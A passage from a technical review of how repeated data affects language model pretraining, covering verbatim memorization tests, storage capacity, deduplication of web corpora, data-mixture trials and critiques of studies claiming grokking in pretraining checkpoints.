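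The same reasoning plausibly applies to language models. Once a model predicts a document almost perfectly, further repeats hardly change the model, and a tiny pool contains little to memorize. But the regression matches the experiments only loosely. With the share of repeats fixed, the worst pool size grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the regression, but almost with the square of the number of parameters in the language models. The regression shows that such a peak doesn't require attention, several layers or a particular optimizer, but not that the peak in language models has the same cause.

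### Verbatim memorization is not overfitting

Testing whether a model can recite its training text requires a separate measure from held-out loss. The usual test of verbatim memorization comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The model is given the beginning of a training passage and continues it with the most likely token at each step. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extractable.

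Overfitting, by contrast, concerns text outside the training set. A model can recite some passages while its predictions on new text are still improving. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala et al., 2022) trained models for many epochs on about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia and measured the share of training tokens that each model ranked as the most likely next token. Larger models reached a higher share before held-out loss began to rise. This measure is much looser than requiring a match of 50 exact tokens in a row, because it also counts words that any good model would predict.

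Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on passages that occur up to about 900 times in the training corpus. The share of passages the models could complete grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, number of copies and prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size raised this share by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33 percent of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65 percent from a 450-token prompt. These shares are high because the researchers oversampled text with many copies.

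A model can complete some passages without having memorized them. GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus, completed about 6 percent of the same passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent, so most of its recall was memorization.

However, the number of copies may not be the only cause in such a study. Text that appears hundreds of times on the web often differs from text that appears once, and may be easier to learn.

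### Passages inserted at random

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which passages to repeat. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into web text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models memorized a substantial amount of the inserted text, although it made up only 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

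Recall rose with the number of copies, and the larger model needed fewer copies. But on nearly every test, the same number of copies produced weaker recall when the corpus was larger, because the copies were further apart and made up a smaller share of the text. Predicting recall therefore requires knowing both the number of copies and how much other text the model trained on.

The result also depends on how one tests for memorization. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage significantly lowered the loss, but verbatim recall showed no clear difference until there were 16 copies. With 16 copies of an artificial biography, the same model filled in a missing detail with nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt contained the other details, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

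Changing the training objective can suppress recitation even when a model sees a passage many times. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that trained on book passages repeated up to 128 times. Both used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training objective. Neither model recited the passages, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens.

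### How the trace of one copy fades

When a model sees a text only once, the effect on its loss for that text can largely disappear later in training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares OLMo 2 models that trained on identical data except for the inserted documents. Before a copy of a document appeared, the models' losses on it differed by at most 0.0011 nats per token. The difference jumped right after the copy and shrank as training continued.

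At the end of training, however, early copies were about as easy to detect as late ones. A researcher who looked only at the finished model would conclude that nothing had been forgotten. The late copies were more recent, but the model had trained on them at a lower learning rate, so they left a weaker trace initially. These two effects happened to cancel out in this run, but they might not with a different learning-rate schedule.

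Other studies show how much a text's position in the run can matter. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models with the insertions confined to one part of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. *Apertus* reports a possible effect in the opposite direction, in which passages from the first 9 trillion tokens left a stronger trace than those from the next 3 trillion. Differences in the learning-rate schedule or the loss function could explain the disagreement, but no one has tested this.

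Tirumala and colleagues inserted a set of unfamiliar passages into training once and then continued training on other text. The share of tokens in those passages that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first and then leveled off. Larger models leveled off at a higher share, which the researchers interpret as less forgetting. But larger models also predict unseen text better, so memorization may not explain all of the difference. Inserting the passages several times before returning to normal training raised the final level by about a percentage point, and spacing out the repetitions made hardly any difference.

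### The memorization window

If a model has forgotten a text, training on it again might be almost as useful as training on new text. Zuo and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for spacing repeats. For a passage that the model first sees at some point in training, they define

Δ(τ) = loss at first exposure − loss after τ further tokens

The retention window is the longest interval τ over which Δ stays above a chosen threshold. They put it at 1 to 5 billion tokens for their 100-million-parameter model. The window reflects how much better the model predicts a text than before, not whether it can recite it. They also define a second window, the length of training at which performance on new problems peaks, and call the shorter of the two the "effective" memorization window. This comparison is hard to interpret because the first window is an interval between repeats and the second is a total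 amount of training.

To test the effect of spacing, they repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics problems mixed with different amounts of web text. More web text meant a longer wait before each problem returned:

| Tokens between repeats | Passes over the mathematics at peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | about 30 |
| 0.95 billion | about 125 |
| 1.6 billion | about 175 |

Doubling the interval again, to 3.2 billion tokens, brought no clear improvement. Zuo and colleagues take this as evidence that repeats are safe once the model has had time to forget. But the intervals in the first two rows differ by only 12 percent, which seems too little to explain a fourfold difference in the number of useful passes. Web text also makes the training data more varied, which the researchers concede matters. Adding 0.05 billion tokens of it to the mathematics-only data greatly improved accuracy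 while barely changing the interval. The highest accuracy came at an interval of 0.95 billion tokens, slightly below the range in which most of the memory disappears.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage in bits. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and therefore contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. The amount stored is

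stored bits = bits in the dataset − bits still needed to write it down with the model's help

As the dataset grew, this number rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which the researchers call the model's capacity. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The value is not universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers that memorize random labels.

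Reaching this capacity takes many exposures. The models trained for a million updates on batches of 2,048 strings, or about two billion strings in total. They saw each string about 500 times when the dataset had 4 million distinct strings, and about 250 times when it had 8 million. One model stored only 2.95 million bits from the first dataset and 1.98 million from the second, compared with about 3.6 million from smaller datasets. Morris and colleagues expected both numbers to keep rising with more epochs. The 3.6-bit figure is therefore what a model can hold after very heavy repetition, and it would hold much less after a single pass.

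The measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter casts some doubt on the idea that repeats do harm by using up capacity. At the most harmful repeat count, the repeated pool for Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model had 4.5 million tokens. At a loss of about 3 nats (4.3 bits) per token, memorizing it would take roughly 19 million bits, less than 2 percent of what the model's 344 million parameters could hold. The same calculation gives about 10 percent for the worst case of Hernandez and colleagues. Either memorizing text within an ordinary run uses parameters much less efficiently than the measurement implies, or the damage comes from something other than a lack of capacity.

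### More data than the model can hold

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, which a model can predict partly by learning general patterns. They trained separate models on datasets of different sizes. Held-out loss rose as the amount of information in the dataset approached the model's capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, held-out loss dropped quickly, and the models retained less about individual passages.

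They describe this as the point where "grokking" begins. They suggest this happens because a model with no room left to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to general patterns. Grokking experiments show a similar change from memorizing to generalizing, and Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size is based on a similar idea.

But in these experiments, the improvement appears across separate runs with more data, not late in a single run. Limited capacity can't explain the classic case either, because the modular-division network had ample capacity to memorize its whole training set and still eventually generalized. The pattern that Morris and colleagues found is better described as double descent over dataset size, a term they also use.

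### Which memories need repetition

Seeing a passage once lowers a model's loss on it, at least for a while, and in some tests that is enough to change an answer. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question in the training data raised accuracy on three standard test sets. Two of these are multiple-choice, so a slight drop in the loss on the right option can change which option the model picks. The models mostly did no better on other questions from the same sets, so they had memorized particular questions without improving at the task.

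Verbatim recall of ordinary prose usually takes many more exposures, such as the 16 copies in the Wikipedia example, and the number rises with corpus size. Apparent exceptions need checking. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes retraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after removing every exact copy of 1,000 passages that the original model could recite. The retrained model could still complete a substantial share of them, which near-copies and predictable wording can explain. Morris and colleagues likewise found that models trained on a large deduplicated dataset completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, reports that text memorized after seemingly one exposure often turns out to be a template or a common pattern.

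In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied why some passages need more copies than others to be memorized. They took passages that the Pythia models can recite, excluding code and obvious repeating patterns, and measured whether updates on other text raised or lowered the loss on them. For passages with more than five copies, updates on other text tended to undo what the model had learned, so the copies had to keep restoring it. For passages with up to five copies, other text had almost no effect on average. This suggests that a few exposures are enough when nothing else in the corpus interferes. The evidence is limited, because each group contained only 32 passages and the researchers simulated the updates from saved checkpoints. They also chose passages that the models could still recite at the end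 of training, which favors those that are hard to overwrite.

Models also need repeated exposure to learn facts, but the wording need not be the same each time. Wei and colleagues trained models on either reworded versions or exact copies of the same biographies. Given only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many rewordings recalled personal details more accurately than the one trained on the same number of exact copies.

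## How often real pretraining data repeat

A one-epoch pretraining run can still repeat some text, as with Olmo 3. Nobody has a full count of how often each passage occurs in ordinary pretraining data, unlike in experiments where researchers insert the passages themselves.

A few runs come close to a true single pass. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes one that used 400 billion tokens from a mix of about 450 billion. The run covered 0.89 epochs of each source and didn't sample any document more than once. However, the developers relied on the duplicate removal already applied to each source. Two of the sources are selections from the same web archive, so a page in both could still appear twice.

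### Copies that come from the web

That archive is Common Crawl, which regularly saves snapshots of a large part of the web. A page that stays online for years can enter it many times. For *Olmo 3*, removing exact copies from the English pages of 104 snapshots cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, so each distinct text had occurred three times on average. Removing duplicates from *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, cut it from 786 million documents to 111 million, an average of seven copies per text. For *Dolma* (2024), keeping one copy per web address removed 53 percent of the documents.

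Some widely used corpora keep many of these copies. The developers of FineWeb removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, because models trained on the fully deduplicated version did worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) shows the effect on state-media articles. FineWeb yielded 79 million in English, but only 21 million different web addresses. A model that makes one pass over FineWeb therefore sees such an article almost four times on average. (News articles change little between snapshots. Other pages may differ more from one copy to the next.)

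According to an explanation cited in *FineWeb2* (2025), removing copies can hurt because some of the worst text on the web is unique. Removing the copies of decent pages gives that text a larger share of the corpus.

The most duplicated documents are usually worthless too. *CMASS* (2026) found that the largest groups of identical documents in ClimbMix, another pretraining corpus, were mostly website boilerplate and pages where text extraction had failed. Almost 20 percent of documents shorter than 32 tokens had an exact copy, compared with 0.3 percent of those longer than 16,384 tokens.

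### Near-copies

A single changed date is enough to hide a copy from an exact comparison. To find near-copies, developers break each document into short overlapping sequences of words and compare the sets. The similarity J of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair would take too long, so a method called MinHash picks out likely pairs. With the settings in *CMASS*, it finds a pair with probability

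1 − (1 − J⁷)⁷³

The chance of detecting a pair of near-duplicate documents is 99.8 percent at a similarity of J = 0.7, about 44 percent at J = 0.5 and under 2 percent at J = 0.3. The method detects a page with a new footer but misses almost every paraphrase or translation.

Near-copies made up 23 percent of the Olmo 3 documents that remained after exact deduplication. The developers then removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes from otherwise different documents, which cut the text by 14 percent. Rates vary between collections. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) applied the same deduplication method to two collections from the same crawler and removed 22.4 percent of the Armenian documents but only 0.9 percent of the Russian ones. The authors attribute the difference to Armenian news sites, not to the method.

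*K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model with 70 billion parameters, reports that small groups of near-copies often contain versions of one page that changed over the years, such as a staff list. Groups of 1,000 or more are mostly templates, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions.

*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that Shilov and colleagues found near-copies add to memorization at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies.

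### Repeats that developers add

After removing accidental copies, developers now often repeat some data on purpose, which is a change from a few years ago. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) explains that its developers did not add extra copies of any source because they worried about memorization. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes a final training stage of 500 billion tokens that made several passes over a high-quality mixture.

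Developers disagree about which text deserves extra copies. The K2-V2 team used the original number of copies as a sign of quality. They gave a web document a weight of 3 if it had two to five copies, and up to 10 if it had more than 1,000. *FineWeb2* criticizes this scheme because it favors the most duplicated documents, which tend to be low quality. Its own weights depend on how often quality filters reject documents with a given number of copies. The boilerplate in ClimbMix supports the criticism, but the problem matters little for K2-V2 because documents with more than 1,000 copies supplied less than 0.01 percent of its training mix. The Olmo 3 developers ignored the number of copies and used a quality classifier to choose which pages to repeat.

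Other developers repeat whole sources:

- The models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained for four epochs on about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text before a final stage on other data.
- For OLMo 2's mid-training, a shorter stage after the main run, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces a table of how much of each source the developers used. Values above 100 percent mean repetition, so 400 percent is four passes.
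- Zuo and colleagues cite the report on Microsoft's Phi-4, which describes gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text. They also cite SmolLM2, whose progress leveled off early when its mathematics data repeated for around ten epochs.

An overall epoch count can hide how often individual sources repeat. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) documents a run of about 27 trillion tokens. The main phase used 20 trillion tokens from a pool of 23 trillion, or 0.87 passes, and the next phase made 1.04 passes over a smaller pool. But the developers built each pool by multiplying every source by its own number of epochs, so one pass over the pool is three passes over any source that they entered three times.

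The same content can also repeat in different forms, which a count of identical documents would miss. K2-V2's training data contain one collection of code in three versions: the original files, files with a section moved to the end for the model to fill in, and files grouped by project. Many of its best web pages appear once as plain pages and again with questions and answers attached. Olmo 3's mid-training mix includes question sets made from Wikipedia articles, which were already in the pretraining mix.

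### Texts with the same meaning

Whether a translation counts as a repeat may depend on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested this by comparing gradients, the directions in which training on different texts would change a model's parameters. They altered each of 1,000 educational web texts in several ways, such as deleting 5 percent of the words, capitalizing every other letter, or translating it into Chinese, French or German. As a baseline, they compared unrelated English texts.

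In weak models, the language of a text affected its gradient more than the content did, so a text and its translation often produced gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, texts with the same meaning produced clearly more similar gradients. The effect also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level in fewer updates.

Kazdan and colleagues turn this into a formula for the number of effectively independent documents. Suppose a model trains on n documents that express K equally common meanings, and let ρ be the similarity of the gradients from two texts with the same meaning, from 0 to 1. Then

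n_eff ≈ n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

A corpus of 10 million documents might contain a million different meanings, each expressed ten times in different words. For a model with a ρ of 0.01, the documents are worth about 9.1 million independent ones, so almost all the material is new. For a model with a ρ of 0.5, they are worth about 1.7 million, which is closer to six passes over a smaller corpus. The number of exposures therefore depends on the model as well as the corpus.

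To see how common such overlaps are, the researchers used a separate model to represent 192 million web documents as vectors. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbor. In small samples, the average gap shrank roughly as N^(−2/d), where N is the sample size, as expected for vectors scattered evenly in d dimensions. Above about 10 million documents, the gap shrank much faster.

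A simple calculation suggests that small samples look cleaner because they usually separate documents from their twins. If a document has a single twin in the collection, a random sample of one million contains that twin about 0.5 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 million contains it about half the time. In a collection of 44 million synthetic documents, the break came about ten times earlier, which Kazdan and colleagues attribute to lower diversity. The smaller collection may explain some of that difference, since a sample of a given size captures a larger share of its twins.

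The evidence that such overlap harms training is weaker. The researchers trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small models followed the usual scaling trend even with small pools, but larger models did increasingly worse than that trend, so a forecast based on the small models would have been too optimistic. A correction with three fitted constants predicted the losses to within about 0.8 percent on average.

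However, these pools produced exact copies, because models that recognize paraphrases were too expensive to train. An exact copy gives the same gradient as the original in any model, weak or capable, so the runs cannot test the part of the theory about meaning. The larger models also trained on proportionally more tokens, so the largest went through each pool about ten times as often as the smallest. A paraphrase whose gradient is similar to the original's is partly redundant but not necessarily harmful, and paraphrases can teach a model more than exact copies do, as the Hubble biographies showed.

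### Why small trial runs recommend the wrong mixture

Developers often choose how much of each source to use by training on a small budget first. This goes wrong when a good source is scarce. As in two-set training, a source of n tokens that supplies a share h of T training tokens gets hT/n passes, a relation that *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) also uses. Take a source of 100 million tokens, a trial run of 400 million and a full run of 8 billion:

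| Share of training from the source | Passes in the trial | Passes in the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 40 |
| 10 percent | 0.4 | 8 |
| 2.5 percent | 0.1 | 2 |

A 50 percent share may well look best in the trial, since two passes over good text do no harm. The full run would then make 40 passes over the same text, which the trial did not test.

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured this error with 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and an ample supply of web text. In a trial of 234 million tokens, a model with 1.17 billion parameters did best when trained only on Wikipedia, which meant two passes over the articles. With 3.74 billion tokens, training only on Wikipedia would have meant 32 passes, but the best share of Wikipedia was 15 percent, or 4.8 passes.

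They address this by shrinking the source in proportion to the budget. In the example above, a trial with a twentieth of the tokens would use only 5 million tokens of the source, so a share of 50 percent would again mean 40 passes. With a sixteenth of the full budget, this method gave a share of 5 percent Wikipedia text for the 1.17-billion-parameter model. That was 10 percentage points from the best share, while the ordinary trial was off by 85. On medical abstracts, this method was off by 15 points and the ordinary trial by 70.

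The matched trial has a smaller advantage over a more careful method. When Zhou and colleagues extrapolated from two ordinary trials of different lengths, the Wikipedia error fell to 9 points, but this took about three times as much compute as the single matched trial. For a model with 30 million parameters, matching did worse than the ordinary trial. That model did best with 24 passes in the full run, and a sixteenth of the source gave it too little to learn from.

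Matching the number of passes still leaves the shrunken source with a sixteenth as many unique tokens per parameter, and Chai and Xiong found that repetition does more harm when that ratio is low. This may be why the matched trials mostly recommended too little of the scarce source. The researchers also judged mixtures only by the loss on held-out text of the scarce kind, so the best shares for a general-purpose model could differ.

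### From one exposure to several hundred

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often current models see their text:

| Text | Exposures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most pages in a well-deduplicated corpus | 0 or 1 | *OPEN-1B*, *Olmo 3* |
| News articles in a corpus deduplicated only within snapshots | about 4 on average | *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* |
| Text that developers repeat on purpose | about 3 to 12 | *Olmo 3*, *Loop the Loopies!*, Zuo and colleagues |
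| Long passages quoted in many documents | up to several hundred | Estimate from *Olmo 3* |
| Equations in the modular-division run | about 110,000 | Power and colleagues |

The estimate for quoted passages is based on how the Olmo 3 developers removed duplicates. They split the corpus into 57 parts and searched each part separately, keeping at least one copy of a passage in each. A passage could therefore survive 57 times, and the pages containing it can each appear up to seven times, which gives about 400 exposures. Passages under 500 bytes can exceed this, as can templates in less thoroughly cleaned corpora.

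Even 400 exposures are less than a hundredth of the toy figure, but the spacing between exposures also matters. An update in the Olmo 3 7B run would fade over about 33,000 of the 1.5 million steps, so a passage has to occur about 45 times to return, on average, before the update from its previous occurrence has faded. A page with seven copies returns only about every 200,000 steps, while a passage with 400 copies returns about every 4,000.

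By that measure, the parts of a corpus that could count as heavily repeated are legal and website templates, software licenses, and famous passages such as scripture. Small specialized sources could also count if developers trained on them for far more than the dozen or so epochs they now report.

Simple facts probably belong there too, if every wording of a fact counts as a repeat. The multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has only 144 entries, and school pages, forums and code contain them in many forms. Each entry may well appear more often in a language model's training than each equation did in the division network's. But the language model is trained on the whole table, so there are no unseen entries on which it could show delayed generalization.

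## Do pretraining checkpoints show delayed generalization?

The whole multiplication table appears in a language model's training data, so researchers who look for grokking in pretraining need other examples for the training and held-out sets. They usually work with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Checkpoints clearly show that some abilities appear late, but it is much harder to establish whether they appear after the model has memorized something.

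### What the classical definition needs

The usual definition of grokking, as in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), implies three requirements:

- training examples that the model has fitted
- held-out examples of the same task
- a delay between success on the training examples and success on the held-out ones

Modular division meets all of these conditions. But in pretraining, the model never fits its whole corpus, and people test it on tasks, such as answering exam questions, that differ from its training task.

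Researchers have therefore used substitutes. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared training loss with success at copying random strings. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) compared the loss on training passages with accuracy on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) compared grammar questions whose key phrase occurs in the training text with those whose key phrase does not.

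| Study | In place of fitted training examples | In place of held-out examples | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues (modular division) | Training equations, close to 100 percent correct | The other equations in the table | about 100,000 updates |
| Lv and colleagues | A training loss that has leveled off | Copying from a list of random strings | about 10 billion tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Training passages with low, stable loss | Benchmark questions after light fine-tuning | 120,000 to 485,000 updates |
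| Muckatira and colleagues | Grammar questions with a key phrase from the training text, 80 percent correct | Grammar questions of the same kind without such a phrase | 100 to 900 updates |

Only the grammar study scores the same task in the same way on both sides.

### Low loss and late benchmark scores in OLMoE

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained in nearly a single pass over its data. They used ten checkpoints, spaced about 120,000 updates apart, and 10,000 training passages from each of four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry.

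A passage counted as memorized from a given checkpoint onward if its loss ℓ met two conditions there and at every later checkpoint:

ℓ ≤ ε and |ℓ − ℓ_final| ≤ δ

Here ℓ_final is the loss at the last checkpoint. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain so that 20 to 25 percent of the passages would qualify before the end of training.

To measure generalization, they fine-tuned each checkpoint for three epochs on a small set of instructions, because the raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly. They then tested it on benchmark questions from the same domain, excluding the 10% that, according to a detection method, the model was most likely to have seen in training.

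Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after many passages had met the memorization test. Mathematics and code required more of these passages than the other domains did. Passages met the test at very different times. There was no single point when the model had fitted its corpus, or a later point when it began to generalize everywhere.

Li and colleagues therefore looked for what they call local grokking. They grouped passages by the checkpoint at which the loss settled, and questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them reliably. They then paired the groups one to one by the similarity of their texts. Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, the conference version of the study, give the times for four pairs from mathematics:

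| Loss settled at update | Answers settled at update | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In each pair, the accuracy curve jumps after the loss curve flattens. The delay is longer for passages that settled later, which the researchers attribute to harder material.

### How the grouping shapes the curves

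Each delay in the table is just the difference between the two times that define the groups. A passage joins the group for update 125,000 only if its loss hardly changes after that, so the group's loss curve has to be flat from then on. A question joins the group for update 490,000 only if that is the first checkpoint from which the model answers it reliably, so the group's accuracy has to jump there.

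The jump would appear even if the model learned nothing between checkpoints. Suppose it answers each question correctly with probability 0.7 at every checkpoint, independently. Under a strict version of the rule, the questions that settle at the fifth checkpoint are those that it gets wrong at the fourth and right at the fifth through tenth. These make up

0.3 × 0.7⁶ ≈ 3.5 percent

of the questions, or about 350 out of 10,000, and accuracy on them leaps from 0 to 100 percent. (The actual rule tolerates one later error, which makes the jump slightly less sharp.) OLMoE did improve on the benchmarks as a whole, but the curves for these groups can't show how suddenly.

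The order of events within the pairs is also weak evidence. Li and colleagues concentrated on passages that settled early, because these leave more checkpoints to study afterwards, but most of the possible partners for an early group come later. If each of the ten checkpoints has one group of questions and the pairing is random, the four earliest groups of passages will all be paired with later groups of questions about a quarter of the time.

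One way to avoid the problem would be to sort the questions using one training run and plot their accuracy in another.

### Low loss on text the model has not seen

The memorization test is also very lenient. To check its sensitivity on chemistry texts, the researchers varied the loss threshold ε from 1.5 to 2.0. In nats per token, a loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22 percent. A model that could recite the passage would give probabilities close to 100 percent. A typical 800-million-parameter model averages a loss of about 2.0 on text it has never seen, so a passage can pass this test just by being fairly predictable.

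Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can settle before the model trains on it. They write that earlier work might count this as generalization, but that it differs from generalization to new tasks. If the model can predict a passage accurately before training on it, it has generalized to that passage. So for an unknown share of the passages, the delay is between two kinds of generalization, predicting ordinary mathematical web pages and solving mathematics problems after fine-tuning. Problem-solving could well take longer even if the model memorized nothing. Looking up when each passage occurred in training would show how large that share is.

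Muckatira and colleagues also object that fine-tuning every checkpoint makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining alone.

### Converging routes

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues used this structure to see whether the model kept changing after the loss on a passage had settled.

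A passage's route is the list, layer by layer, of the experts that together carried 70 percent of the routing weight. The distance between two passages is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one route into the other. Early in training, almost all passages took the same route. The routes then diverged, but after the loss settled, those of passages from the same domain became more alike again, especially in the early layers. Routes also changed more smoothly from one layer to the next.

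Two checks support this result. Distances between mathematics and code passages did not steadily decline, so the convergence is not a general drift of the router. The researchers also found the same trends in a 55-million-parameter model they trained themselves.

The claim that routing can replace benchmark tests has less support. Across checkpoints, the correlation between route distance and accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98, depending on the domain. But the researchers included only checkpoints after accuracy began to rise steadily, which left about four to six per domain, judging by the values of their rank correlations. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily will be strongly correlated. The researchers also prove a bound that links simpler routing to better generalization, but the proof assumes a fixed router, so it cannot explain why the routes converge.

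The routing results are good evidence that a model can keep reorganizing how it processes a passage while its loss on that passage hardly changes. Nanda and colleagues saw something similar in a network trained on modular addition, but that network had clearly memorized its training pairs first.

### Grammar questions with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues trained their own models, with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, on web text from C4. Training lasted only 2,000 updates, or about 200 million tokens, and they saved a checkpoint every 100 updates. They trained the 60-million-parameter model three times from different random starts.

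The test questions came from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of English sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing yields 50 percent accuracy.

For each pair, the researchers extracted the shortest phrases that contain the error and the context needed to spot it, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. They then measured how much later the unexposed pairs reached 80 percent accuracy:

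| Phenomenon | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Delay in updates, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 1 | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 2 | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 1 | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 2 | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
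| Sentences like "There is soon to be a cat existing" | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

To check whether the delay was due to chance, they randomly split each set 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. In five of the six sets, the real delay was significantly longer than the delays from the random splits in at least two runs. They dropped the set without a delay from the rest of the analysis.

The internal changes are consistent with the models learning grammar. In the first determiner–noun set, one attention head directed almost none of its attention from the noun to the preceding "this" or "these" at update 100. By the time the unexposed pairs reached 80 percent, that share had risen by 81 percentage points. This shows that the model had learned the relevant dependency, but the same change would appear if no memorization had come first.

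### Common words as another explanation

Word frequency, rather than direct exposure, may explain the difference between the two groups of pairs. "This sketch" is more likely to occur in 200 million tokens of text if "sketch" is a common word. The words in exposed pairs are therefore probably more common, and a model learns common words sooner. The random splits match the sizes of the groups but not their word frequencies, so comparing against them can't rule out this explanation.

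Muckatira and colleagues cite a finding by Ruzzetti and colleagues that word frequency has only a small effect on fully trained models' grammar test scores. That is weak evidence about the first 2,000 updates, when a model is still learning what most words mean.

A pair counts as exposed if its phrase occurs anywhere in the 2,000 updates, so at update 500 the exposed group still includes pairs whose phrases haven't yet appeared in training. If the model already does better on those pairs than on the unexposed ones, exposure to the phrase can't be the cause of that difference.

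An exposed pair may also have only its wrong phrase in the training text. For example, "student perform" is an error in "The student perform", but it also occurs in correct sentences such as "This helped the student perform better". If this kind of exposure has any effect, it should make the model worse on the pair.

The choice of phenomena also limits the result, because "five out of six" describes only those in which a delay of this length was measurable, not English grammar as a whole. Of the 67 sets, the researchers excluded 19 that the models learned too early and 27 on which accuracy never reached 80 percent. Further requirements left six. The researchers did not require models to learn the exposed pairs first, so the selection did not directly create the delay. It may even have removed longer delays, since they also excluded sets on which accuracy for unexposed pairs never reached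 80 percent.

### A short delay in an unfinished model

Even if exposure did cause the delay in the grammar study, that delay would be far shorter than in modular division, where generalizing took about 100 times as many updates as fitting the training equations. The typical times in the grammar study suggest a factor of roughly 1.5 to 3.

The models had not fitted their training text either. Training loss fell from 7.59 at update 100 to 4.00 at update 2,000. A loss of 4.00 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 2 percent. The whole delay therefore occurs while the model is learning fastest, rather than during a plateau after it has fitted the training text.

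A fixed threshold can also turn a small difference in accuracy into a long delay. Muckatira and colleagues report that accuracy on irregular past participles rises only from 75 to 79 percent between updates 600 and 2,000. At that rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 350 updates. A continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences, mostly rose over the same period as accuracy, so the threshold affects how many updates the improvement seems to take, but not whether it occurs.

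Exposed pairs were also ahead of unexposed pairs in the larger and smaller models. On most sets, the smallest model reached the threshold on unexposed pairs earlier than the largest. The researchers suggest that limited capacity forces a small model to find general patterns sooner, but the largest model trained with half the learning rate, which could explain the difference just as well.

### Induction heads

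In the best-documented sudden change in pretraining, models improve on training text and new text with no visible delay between the two. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training to look for induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated passages.

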